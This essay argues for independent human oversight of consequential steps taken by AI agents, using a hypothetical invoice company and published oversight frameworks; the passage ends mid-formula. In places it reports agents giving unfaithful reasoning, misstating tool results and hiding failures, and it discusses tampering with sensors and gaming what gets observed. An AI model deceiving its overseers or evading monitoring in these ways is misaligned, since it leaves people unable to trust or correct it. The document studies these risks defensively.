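# Independent human oversight of every consequential step an AI system takes

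## The demand for independent oversight and the argument behind it

The demand for independent human oversight of AI is that whenever an AI system does something that matters, a person should be able to check it using evidence the system did not supply. The demand applies above all to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row. An agent can cause harm directly, for example by moving money or deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only if someone acts on it.

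The general idea of human oversight is older and looser than the demand for independent oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises the consequential act; and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the system. A company can claim a human in the loop in any of these senses even if that person sees only what the agent reports. Mitchell and colleagues write that the phrase describes a meaningful solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

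Testing a system before release does not remove the need for oversight while it runs. Agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions one might take, and inspecting only the finished output misses errors made along the way. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight, and *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission forum, argues that there must be proof of oversight for each action, because a model that passed every check before deployment can still cause a loss through a series of actions that each look harmless.

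### One invoice from start to finish

A hypothetical company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers. An invoice for packaging arrives by email. An agent opens the attachment, reads the amount, searches the purchasing system for the matching order, opens the warehouse's delivery note and compares the quantities. It then looks up the supplier and finds that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file. It changes the supplier's record, enters a payment and emails the supplier to say the money is on its way.

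Each of these actions is a step, and so is running a command or handing part of the job to another agent. The whole task takes about 50 steps, most of them lookups that change nothing. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) proposes recording everything an agent does on its user's own machine. The proposal breaks a step into five parts: who acted, the type of action (observe, create, mutate or execute), the target, the content and the time. For the changed bank account, the actor is the invoice agent, the type is "mutate", the target is the supplier's record and the content is the new account number. None of the five parts gives the reason for the change, so an overseer (the person responsible for checking the agent's steps and able to stop or reverse them) has to look for it in the agent's own words.

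Those words are in the transcript, the running text of the agent's session, which holds its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results. Suppose that just before the account change, the transcript includes a statement that the supplier has confirmed the new details. This proves only that the agent wrote the statement. Checking the company's mail server for a message from the supplier can help to show whether anyone there confirmed the details. The server's log is a small example of an observer, a mechanism outside the agent that records what the agent does.

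An audit trail is an ordered record of steps, approvals and outcomes from which someone can reconstruct events later. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions both during a run and after it. Their list of what to log includes inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, such as plans the agent rejected. An observer can capture the tool calls and outcomes without the agent's help, but a rejected plan exists only in text that the agent produced. An overseer can use both kinds of evidence, provided the log identifies the source of each entry.

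The last piece is the approval gate, a point where a step waits until someone allows it. In the invoice company a gate could sit in the payment software and hold every transfer until a clerk releases it. It matters that the gate sits there. If the agent itself had to decide when to ask for approval, a faulty agent might simply not ask, and Shankar, responding to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, accordingly wants the trigger for oversight to be independent of the system under oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reserves such gates for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of the ordinary. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing system on the same plan. Routine reorders go through untouched, while a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's limit goes to the procurement director, who sees the proposed terms, the supplier evidence and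 market analysis behind them, and the rule that sent the case upstairs. (If agents also compiled the market analysis, the director is checking their work partly against their own evidence.)

The invoice company's agents handle 200 invoices a day, at about 50 steps each. Of these 10,000 steps, 100 pay money or change a supplier's bank details. (There are fewer of these than invoices because the agents combine invoices from the same supplier into one payment and hold back disputed ones.) The company treats these 100 steps as consequential, meaning that they can cause serious or irreversible effects, alone or as part of a sequence. Reading all 10,000 steps at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. One clerk can review the 100 consequential steps in five hours, at three minutes each.

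### Checking before, during and after

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, groups oversight of agents by when it happens. Steering shapes the agent's task, permissions and working conditions before a run begins. Real-time monitoring helps people notice consequential failures during the run, and post-hoc auditing reconstructs what happened afterward. The primer treats all three as necessary but none as sufficient. An approval gate adds another kind of advance check, made before a single step in the middle of a run.

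Of all these checks, only the gate puts a person's decision between an agent's attempt at a particular step and its effect. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which codes the public evidence on how agent systems handle oversight, credits a system with a checkpoint only if a pause, verification, request or review comes before a consequential action. A general statement about a human in the loop earns partial credit unless the timing and the class of action are clear. If an agent asks about an irreversible action after taking it, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange notification rather than control. Gates cause delays, so the packaging supplier has to wait for its money while the clerk is at lunch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also warns that a person who approves every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

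Checking during a run means watching the steps as they happen, with the power to stop the next one. The watcher may be a person or an automated reader, a program (often another AI model) that reads the records first and passes suspicious ones to a person. This kind of check can catch a pattern that no single gate would show, such as a change of bank details followed two minutes later by an unusually large payment to the same supplier. Such a pattern may also lead to tighter rules for the remaining steps. In the purchasing system of *Agent-Native Applications*, software reads the recent audit trail and, if the agent's behaviour looks riskier, can lower the amount the agent may commit alone or require human review of every newly found supplier. Checking during a run is difficult because an agent may finish all 50 steps before a watcher has understood the tenth.

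Review after the fact is free of that pressure. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on one payment, comparing the audit trail with the bank statement and this month's suppliers with last year's, but the money may be gone by then. Data & Society lists four components of effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. A later review can provide plenty of observation, but it comes too late to control the payment in question. It can still change the next run through new permissions or an added gate.

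### Two precedents and their passage into AI

Both the gate and the later review have precedents. The two-person rule, which armed forces apply to nuclear weapons, requires two authorised people to be present during any work on a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. Banks apply a similar rule when one employee enters a large transfer and a colleague releases it. In the invoice company, the agent takes the first employee's place. The analogy holds only to the extent that the second person can examine the evidence directly. Two soldiers can both see the weapon, but a clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice has to rely on the agent's account.

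The flight recorder, by contrast, is used after the event. It stores readings from the aircraft's systems in a case built to survive a crash. It does not prevent anything on the flight it records, but it gives investigators evidence that does not depend on the crew's memory or survival.

The first calls for independent oversight of AI drew on aviation accident investigation. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, published *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*, an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It began with the recent crash of a driverless car and described similar dangers in financial trading, healthcare, communications and transport, which all depend on sophisticated algorithms. Shneiderman proposed planning oversight before a system goes into use, continuous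 monitoring while it runs, and retrospective analysis after a failure. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), a set of lecture slides, paired continuous monitoring with the US Federal Reserve and retrospective analysis with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The slides also raised the issues of how independent a board is and whether it can subpoena evidence and enforce its recommendations. Shneiderman's later *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board* asked whether a counterpart to the NTSB could do for algorithms what the NTSB had done for civil aviation.

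An accident board needs records to examine, so the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal status. They argued that such a record would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and hence to holding anyone responsible. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield, who was by then writing the code for a software version, described the device as a conceptually very simple data logger. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a draft open standard for a module that securely records what a robot senses, what its motors do and what its controller decides.

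*Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) combined these strands in a joint proposal. It brought Shneiderman, Winfield and Jirotka together with a former chairman of the NTSB and experts from NASA, insurance and law. The paper proposed that independent auditors examine highly automated systems under three headings: risk assessments before use, audit trails during operation, and adherence to the rules of each jurisdiction. As in financial auditing, the auditors would check compliance with rules that have a yes-or-no answer. Insurers, courts and government agencies would provide the pressure to take part. For instance, an insurer might refuse to cover a fleet of driverless cars that did not keep continuous logs.

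In discussing audit trails, Falco and colleagues credit the flight recorder with a pivotal role in making aviation safe, but they do not think a recorder is enough. Investigators also collect testimony and physical evidence, then interpret all of it together. In 2021 there was no standard recorder or established procedure for such investigations for social robots or for AI systems under human control. Financial trading systems, one of their examples, already record each trade routinely, yet an investigator may need to know more about how the machine contributed to the decision. The invoice company is in much the same position if it pays by bank transfer, because it has an excellent record of each payment but a much poorer record of the reasons for it.

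The 2021 proposal focused on large, life-critical systems and left each industry to decide which of them needed auditing. The demand made of AI agents is for outside evidence on each consequential step, provided before the step takes effect if it is irreversible.

### The argument in six premises

The argument for that demand has six premises. Premise 2 is the reason for wanting outside evidence. The other five concern whether a person can get that evidence and do something useful with it.

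1. The steps that matter can stand apart from the rest. The clerk's five-hour day depends on a short list: payments and changes of bank details. If harm can come from a step that is not on the list, the clerk never sees it. An agent might, for example, edit the setting that says how far an invoice may exceed its order before anyone objects. No money moves that day, but from then on overcharges pass without comment. The extremes are easy to sort. Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, writes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgement, where assembling documents within tight permissions may not. If nobody can sort the cases in between, the company must choose between reading all 10,000 steps and living with a gap of unknown size.

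2. The system's own account is not enough evidence of what it did. Were this false, the clerk could read the agent's summary and approve on the strength of it, and outside recorders would be a needless expense. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, misrepresented what their tools had returned, or filed reports that concealed failures. No intent to deceive is necessary. An agent that misreads a delivery note will report the wrong quantity in perfectly good order. Some people expect better training to make vigilant oversight unnecessary in time, to which Mitchell and colleagues answer that the strong version of this hope relies on future advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

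3. A complete and trustworthy record can come from somewhere other than the system. Zhang builds on exactly this division: the design treats the agent as untrusted and places its trust in a separate program that records the agent's actions. If no such record is possible, an overseer is back to the agent's word, perhaps without knowing it. Completeness is the harder half to check from the inside, because a payment made through a channel that nobody recorded leaves the same blank as a payment that never happened. Trustworthiness calls for a record that is tamper-evident, that is, built so that people can detect any later change or deletion even if they could not prevent it. Zhang excludes from the design's guarantees anyone with full control of the computer, who could stop the recorder and rebuild its history. A company that relies on a record with such holes is checking whatever happens to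 be in the file.

4. A person who sees the record judges it well enough. The clerk has three minutes to compare the new account number with the old one and perhaps to ring the supplier on a number from an earlier contract. Suppose that one of the 100 steps each day is fraudulent and that the clerk's miss rate, the share of harmful steps that a check lets through, is 30 per cent. Over 20 working days about six fraudulent steps then go ahead, each with a signature on it. The signature can make matters worse, because colleagues further down the line will take the payment as checked. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. If judgement under these conditions is poor, a flawless audit trail will mostly help to explain the losses later.

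5. Checking can keep pace with the work. Let the company grow to 2,000 invoices a day with nothing else changed, and the 100 consequential steps become 1,000. At three minutes each they take 50 hours, more than six clerks' working day. With a single clerk on an eight-hour shift, each step gets about 29 seconds. The company can hire, let payments queue, accept the 29 seconds or reduce its coverage, which here means the share of consequential steps that a person checks. Hiring has its own limit. The letter in The Business Times quotes a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, and adds that the figures will differ from one workflow to another. If checking falls behind for good, "every consequential step" shrinks to a sample, which may still be worth having but is a weaker promise.

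6. The overseer is free of the interests under check. This is independence of the person, as distinct from independence of the evidence. Imagine that the clerk's manager earns a bonus for invoices paid on time. Every payment the clerk holds back costs the manager something, and the clerk knows it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should also be the one to approve it. The same trouble can arise among outside auditors, whose fees come from the companies they examine. Falco and colleagues, who hold financial auditing up as their model, make an exception for malfeasance and fraud and name Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Their remedy is to license auditors of AI systems, so that one who falsifies a finding stands to lose more, through fines or expulsion from the profession, than a client could offer.

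## Which steps count as consequential

The clerk at the invoice company has a manageable workload because someone listed only 100 of the 10,000 daily steps as consequential. Premise 1 is true to the extent that a company can draw up such a list without omitting harmful steps or filling it with harmless ones. Four criteria guide the choice: whether anyone can undo the step, how much is at stake, whether the step reaches outside the agent's workspace, and whether it changes permissions or records that oversight depends on.

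An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong hour, but it can recover a payment only if the recipient or a bank cooperates. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, adds that a change may be hard to reverse because it triggers obligations elsewhere, such as a contract or a sale. The company therefore has to ask whether it could undo a change's effects as well as the entry in its own database. The clerk can restore a supplier's old account number in seconds, but that does not bring back money already sent to the new one.

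Whether a step counts as consequential must depend on the size of the possible loss, whether in money, harm to people or legal liability, as well as on whether the step can be undone. IMDA lists sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data among the irreversible actions that may need approval. If the invoice agents send one email per invoice, applying that list strictly would mean the clerk reviews 300 steps a day instead of 100, and most of the extra reading would be emails saying that payment is on its way.

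The workspace is the set of files, accounts and systems that the company has set aside for the agent's job. The company can usually repair damage inside the workspace by restoring a backup, but repairs outside it depend on other people, so a step that affects anything outside the workspace deserves more suspicion.

Changes to oversight settings also count as consequential, because later checks depend on those settings. The first three criteria could miss an agent loosening the limit on overcharges or shortening how long the mail server keeps its logs, because both changes are internal and easy to reverse. A consequential step is therefore one that could cause a serious loss the company could not readily undo, or one that weakens the company's ability to notice or stop such a loss. Changes to oversight settings should be rare at the invoice company, so 100 a day is still a fair figure for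 the clerk's list.

### Unusual steps and forbidden steps

IMDA also recommends checkpoints for atypical behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This is sensible because an unusual step may be a symptom of a fault. But how often a step occurs has little to do with how much harm it can do. Paying a familiar supplier is routine but consequential every time, and looking up a delivery note from 2019 is harmless even though it is unusual. A company that reviewed only unusual steps would also stop noticing a fraud once it had happened every week for a few months.

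A forbidden step is one the agent may never take, so software can block it without a person's review. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, sorts its own IT support tickets into three categories. About 60 per cent, such as password resets, go to an agent that resolves them without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and updates to live systems. If more steps were forbidden, the engineers would have less to review but would have to do the forbidden work themselves.

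Dayos assigned the tiers by scoring each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. The last criterion concerns how hard the steps are to check rather than the harm they could do. If it counts towards the tier, a dangerous type of ticket could get less review simply because review is awkward. The boundaries between types can also be hard to draw. Access requests are in the most automated tier and permission modifications are in the forbidden one, although granting access often means modifying a permission.

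### Hard cases

Suppose the company grows and, to reduce the clerk's workload, stops sending the clerk payments below $10,000. An agent that owes a supplier $24,000 can then make three payments of $8,000 without the clerk seeing any of them. This can happen without any attempt to evade review, since the supplier may have sent three invoices. The company can apply the threshold to each supplier's running total over 30 days, though it would also need a total for each bank account in case two supplier records share one. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, limits the whole job instead. As IMDA describes it, the human resources director sets a ceiling before each monthly payroll run, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond the authorised limits. Splitting a payment doesn't get around this ceiling, but a wrong payment that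 fits within the margin can still go through.

Two harmless steps can also combine into a harmful one. For example, an agent might read one supplier's price list and later write to a competing supplier. Reading changes nothing, and a message about delivery dates looks innocent unless the reader knows that its figures come from the price list. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that a coding agent's file read can likewise expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished code. The company could treat every outgoing message as consequential once the agent has read something confidential. But its agents look up bank details for nearly every invoice and then email the supplier, so the rule would flag nearly every run. A more useful rule would check whether the recipient owns the data, which requires a record of what the agent has read. Terminal 3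 avoids the problem by keeping salaries and account numbers away from its payroll agent, which works with reference codes instead.

Steps are also hard to classify when their effects are delayed. Suppose an agent edits the script that pays suppliers at the end of each month, and the company merges the edit into its live code today. The merge moves no money, and a programmer could reverse it with one command. Next month a scheduler runs the script, which pays the wrong amounts without any agent taking a step. The merge was the last chance to apply a rule about agents' steps, so the company has to classify it by what the code could do when it runs.

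An approval can also go out of date. Muro's *After 'Allow'* describes a $42,000 supplier payment that passes every check. Three minutes later the supplier comes under fraud review, and two minutes after that the queued payment is ready to execute. The decision was sound when the software made it. To stop the payment, the software would have to check the supplier's status again just before the money leaves.

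A cautious rule would treat handing a task to another agent as seriously as the most serious action the receiving agent could take as a result. The handover itself is only a message and does no harm. If the invoice agent asks a colleague's agent to change a supplier's bank details, a gate in the supplier database will stop the change whichever agent attempts it. But if the second agent belongs to an outside payment firm, the company has no such gate, and the handover is the last step it can stop.

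An agent's failure to act can also be consequential. It might notice that a delivery is short but not put the invoice on hold, or not tell anyone that a supplier has reported a fraud. An approval gate can't catch these omissions because there is no action to classify or stop. The company can catch some of them by listing what ought to happen and by when. A program outside the agent could alert the clerk to any invoice that has been neither paid nor put on hold after ten days. This works only for duties that somebody thought to list, and it checks outcomes rather than steps, so a demand for evidence on every consequential step does not cover it.

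### Single steps and sequences

In several of these cases the harm comes from a combination of steps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for agents, argues that "the unit of harm is a sequence, not a single action". The sequence includes what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran. In one of the paper's scenarios, a coding agent deletes the production database that a live service relies on, using a command that might be routine on a test copy. In another, a malicious instruction hidden in a document passes through several stages of an agent's reasoning before it leads to a harmful action. In a third, one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, harm follows, and the two organisations disagree about whether anyone had authorised it.

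If sequences are the right unit to review, a list of consequential steps seems inadequate, but reviewing every sequence is impractical. A run of 50 steps contains 1,225 pairs of steps, so the company's 200 daily runs contain 245,000 pairs, not counting groups of three or pairs that span different runs.

A rule about single steps can still work if it takes account of what came before. Most of the harmful sequences described here pass through a step that the company can name in advance, such as a payment, an outgoing message, a merge or a handover. The company can keep the gate at that step and use running totals and a record of earlier reads to decide whether to stop it. The clerk also needs to see the history. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. An order to restock an apparently empty warehouse will look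 reasonable to a clerk who sees nothing else, and the clerk can find the error only by tracing the stock figure back to its source.

Harm can build up gradually without any decisive step, for example through dozens of small edits to a supplier's contract terms. Only a review covering weeks of records is likely to find it.

### Rules, the agent or a second model

The definition has to be applied thousands of times a day, and the simplest way to do this is with fixed rules. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files freely by default but needs approval to edit them, run commands or fetch something from the internet. Such rules give the same result every time, an auditor can read them, and an agent cannot change the result by arguing. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers controls like these, which are built into the system, over instructions in the agent's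 prompt.

Fixed rules fail when two different steps look alike. A developer may give Tencent's CodeBuddy standing permission for a command that downloads documentation. A later command can begin the same way but then write a file somewhere unexpected. Tencent handles this by monitoring for suspicious commands and requiring fresh approval for them even where permission already exists, which adds a judgement on top of the rule.

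The agent itself could judge which steps are consequential, since it has the fullest context on what it has read and what it is trying to do. Anthropic's study of how people use Claude, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that the company's coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Only 11 per cent of its stops were to seek approval or confirmation before an action.

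A deeper problem, as with approval gates, is that oversight isn't independent if the agent decides what the clerk reviews, because the mistake that causes the harm can also keep the clerk from seeing the step. Part of Dayos's system has this weakness. People decided which types of ticket the agent could handle alone, but the agent reads each ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated tickets afterwards. An agent's requests for review are still useful if they can only add steps to the clerk's list.

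A separate model can judge context without relying on the agent to ask. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, uses such a model for the small share of actions that lists of permitted commands and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) do not already cover. The model can inspect the workspace before it decides, but its decisions can be inconsistent. Cursor ran the same cases repeatedly to find ones that the model sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, which usually meant that its instructions were too vague. IMDA considers models useful where fixed rules cannot easily define the risk, as with harmful content, which takes many forms.

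### What sorting errors cost

At the invoice company, a fixed rule can find the 100 consequential steps without error because they all go through the payment software or the supplier database. If the agents instead worked by clicking and typing in a browser, as a person would, those steps would be mixed in with thousands of similar clicks, and the company would need a model to pick them out. Suppose the model catches 95 per cent of the consequential steps and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

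| | Sent to a person | Not sent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consequential steps | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other steps | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All steps | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The clerk receives 590 steps, of which only 95, or about one in six, matter. Harmless steps outnumber the others by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. At three minutes each, the 590 steps take 29.5 hours to review, against five hours for the original list. Reducing the wrong flags from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would leave 194 steps, which take just under ten hours. Raising the catch rate from 95 to 99 per cent would catch four more consequential steps a day but would not reduce the clerk's workload. In practice a company often has to trade one error for the other, because a model that flags more readily flags more of both the consequential and the harmless steps.

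The five steps the model misses are not necessarily harmful. If one consequential step a day is fraudulent, as in the earlier example, the model misses on average one of the 20 in a working month. A clerk with a 30 per cent miss rate lets through between five and six of the other 19. The model's misses therefore seem to add little to the clerk's, but its wrong flags may do more harm. If the clerk still has only five hours, each of the 590 flagged steps gets about 31 seconds instead of three minutes, and the clerk's miss rate will probably rise above 30 per cent.

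The calculation also assumes that fraudulent steps are as easy to flag as honest ones and that the misses are random. But a fraudster has reason to make a step look routine. And if the five missed steps are always handovers to outside agents, one part of the company's work gets no oversight, even though the catch rate is 95 per cent.

### How often real agents take irreversible steps

Some evidence supports the assumption that consequential steps are a small minority. For the same study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026 from its public API, which outside developers use to connect their software to Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, so it roughly corresponds to one step. Claude classified each call using the surrounding context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It also scored each call's risk and autonomy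 from 1 to 10.

Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, a category that included sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none.

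At 0.8 per cent, 10,000 steps would include 80 irreversible ones, which a single clerk could review. But irreversibility is only one of the four criteria, and Anthropic's risk scores do not follow it closely. Retrieving patients' medical records, which alters nothing, had an average risk score of 4.4. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2, although a completed trade is hard to reverse. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Nearly half of the calls behind the 0.8 per cent figure were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files many times, and at most a few per cent were for finance. A bank's agents could well have a much higher share of irreversible steps.

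Anthropic also had no reliable way to link separate calls into sessions, so its classifier judged each call separately. Three payments of $8,000 would have been three entries in its data. The 73 per cent figure alone does not show whether people check the steps that matter, because it is compatible with a person overseeing every irreversible call or none of them.

Anthropic uses these results and its data on coding to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. New users of its coding agent let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and intervening when necessary, though it acknowledges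 that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks. It wants policy to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

This is a good argument against sending all 10,000 steps to the clerk, but it does little to weaken the case for requiring approval of the 100. Programmers can usually test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, but a person can intervene in a bank transfer only if they are there before the money leaves.

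### Review by risk in finance

According to the letter in The Business Times, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, already urges institutions in its AI guidelines to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and the scale and nature of their AI use. The letter also lists uncertainty, or how likely the agent is to be wrong, as a relevant factor. A payment that matches its order, its delivery note and a long-standing bank account is less likely to be wrong than a payment of the same size without those matches, though a mistake in either would cost as much.

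In July 2026 MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published a more specific proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, it is for agents that might initiate payments, submit trading orders, approve credit applications, file regulatory reports or settle insurance claims. SAFR places a checkpoint between each of an agent's decisions and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, software first confirms that the action comes from a registered agent, then compares it with the institution's rulebook and assigns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. A tamper-evident log records the decision.

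At the invoice company, the software would deny an attempt to switch off the payment log and send a change of bank details to the clerk. It would let a routine lookup run automatically. An unusual but harmless search could go ahead but be flagged for monitoring, which is what "observe" means. The log also covers automatic decisions, so a reviewer can later look for consequential steps that the software wrongly let through, and the company can estimate how many its classifier misses.

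SAFR leaves the hardest part of the sorting to each institution. The rulebook draws on regulations, customers' instructions and internal policies, but the institution configures it, so a bank eager to automate could set a very high threshold for escalation. Adopting SAFR is also voluntary. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

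The evidence behind each classification also depends on how an institution installs the framework. In what Fintech News Singapore calls native integration, the agent records each action it proposes. An agent that misreads an invoice may supply the same wrong facts to the software that decides whether a person should review the action. The alternative is a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems, so that the amount and account number come from the payment request itself.

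## What makes a check independent

Premise 2 is that an agent's own account is not enough evidence of what it did. Suppose that the clerk at the invoice company approves payments from one-paragraph summaries that the agent writes, and sees nothing else. The clerk is careful and unhurried. A supplier bills for 4,000 boxes but delivers only 400, and the agent misreads the delivery note as 4,000. The agent writes in its summary that the delivery matches the invoice, so the clerk approves the payment. The next day another supplier bills for 4,000 boxes and delivers all of them. The agent writes the same summary except for the supplier's name, and the clerk approves that payment too.

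The clerk had no way to tell the good payment from the bad one. A decision based only on the summary will be the same whenever the summary is the same, so reading more carefully would not have helped, and neither would a second clerk reading the same paragraph. If the agent misreads only one delivery note in 1,000, approving every payment is reasonable, but it is just as reasonable without the clerk, who does nothing to stop the one bad payment.

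The summary still has some value. The clerk can catch a total that doesn't add up, or a payment that would break company policy even if the summary were accurate. If the agent reports that it could not find a delivery note, the clerk should hold the payment, since a mistaken delay does little harm. The clerk should give less weight to a report that all is well, because the misreading that causes a bad payment also produces that report. Premise 2 therefore holds only in a limited form. An agent's account can be enough to stop a consequential step but not to approve one.

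### Three senses of independence

The clerk in this example has no stake in the answer and in that respect is independent, yet all the clerk's evidence comes from the agent. The word "independent" covers three separate properties of a check:

- Independence of evidence: the evidence does not come from the system under check.
- Independence of error: the checker's mistakes are not the same as the system's, or as another checker's.
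- Independence of interest: the checker does not gain from a particular verdict.

A company can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose an outside payment firm runs a second copy of the agent's model, gives it delivery notes straight from the warehouse and earns a fee for each payment it approves. The evidence is independent, but the copy will probably misread the same smudged figure that the original misread, and the fee gives the firm a reason to approve payments.

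Suppose a clerk with a bonus for prompt payment recalculates the totals in the agent's summaries by hand. The clerk's arithmetic errors are unrelated to the agent's, so the clerk will catch most of its wrong sums. But the figures still come from the agent, and the bonus rewards approval. If a retired accountant on a fixed fee instead asks another copy of the agent's model whether the summaries look right, the check has only independence of interest.

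A check that fails to be independent in one sense can fail in another as a result. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary repeats every misstatement in it, so the two make the same errors even though they reason quite differently. Independence of interest depends mostly on employment, fees and law. The other two senses depend on where the evidence comes from and on how checkers make mistakes.

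### Evidence within the system's reach

Evidence from outside the system can also mislead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a second thought experiment, in which an AI system is trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Planning software then searches for actions that lead to pictures people like. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures look good whatever is really happening.

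The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the standard example, a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and the system predicts what they will show over the next hour. The diamond may stay where it is, someone may tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay, or someone may replace it with a fake. In all three cases the overseer sees a diamond on the screen.

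The cameras are separate from the system, but they provide independent evidence only if the system's actions can't change what they show. The company therefore has to check who can alter a source as well as who produces it. The delivery note is independent if the warehouse writes it and the agent can only read it. If the agent can also edit the warehouse's files, the note is little better than a summary written by the agent.

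A commenter in *ARC's first technical report*, a forum discussion of the 2021 paper, pointed out that controlling an observation is easier than controlling the rest of the world, so a system that optimises for good-looking results may prefer bad states that look good. For example, if the invoice company rewards its agents for the number of disputes marked as settled, an agent can mark a dispute in one step, when settling it may take weeks.

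Christiano and colleagues pose an open problem: how to train a model to report facts such as tampering with a camera. A model that predicts the camera pictures accurately may in some sense contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera. A solution would weaken premise 2, because the model's own account would then be informative where the cameras fail. The overseer would still need some reason other than the model's own assurances to believe that the training had worked.

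Cotra also explained in the forum discussion how much an overseer would have to understand. The thief might use technology nobody understands to take the diamond and hack the camera. She still expected a solution to cover that case, provided people could understand that the diamond was gone. The clerk can likewise ask the supplier whether the money arrived and leave an investigator to work out how a payment went missing.

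A practical reply to the vault case is to add unrelated sources of evidence, because falsifying several together is much harder than falsifying one. If the diamond sits on a scale and a guard opens the door once a day, a thief who controls the cameras must also falsify the scale's reading and deceive the guard. When an invoice lists a changed bank account, the company could compare the invoice with the signed contract, ask the bank who owns the account, and call the supplier on an old number.

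Using several sources makes a check harder to fool, but how much harder depends on how unrelated the sources are. Ten cameras on one network give no more protection than one camera against someone who controls the network. A fake diamond of the right weight fools every camera and the scale without any tampering. At a company, the payment screen, the monthly report and the supplier list may all copy account numbers from one database record, so a single edit changes all three.

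### How shared errors weaken a second check

The value of a second source or a second checker depends on how often both fail on the same step. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of harmful steps, and either of them can stop a step. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's miss gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same steps. Then:

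P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

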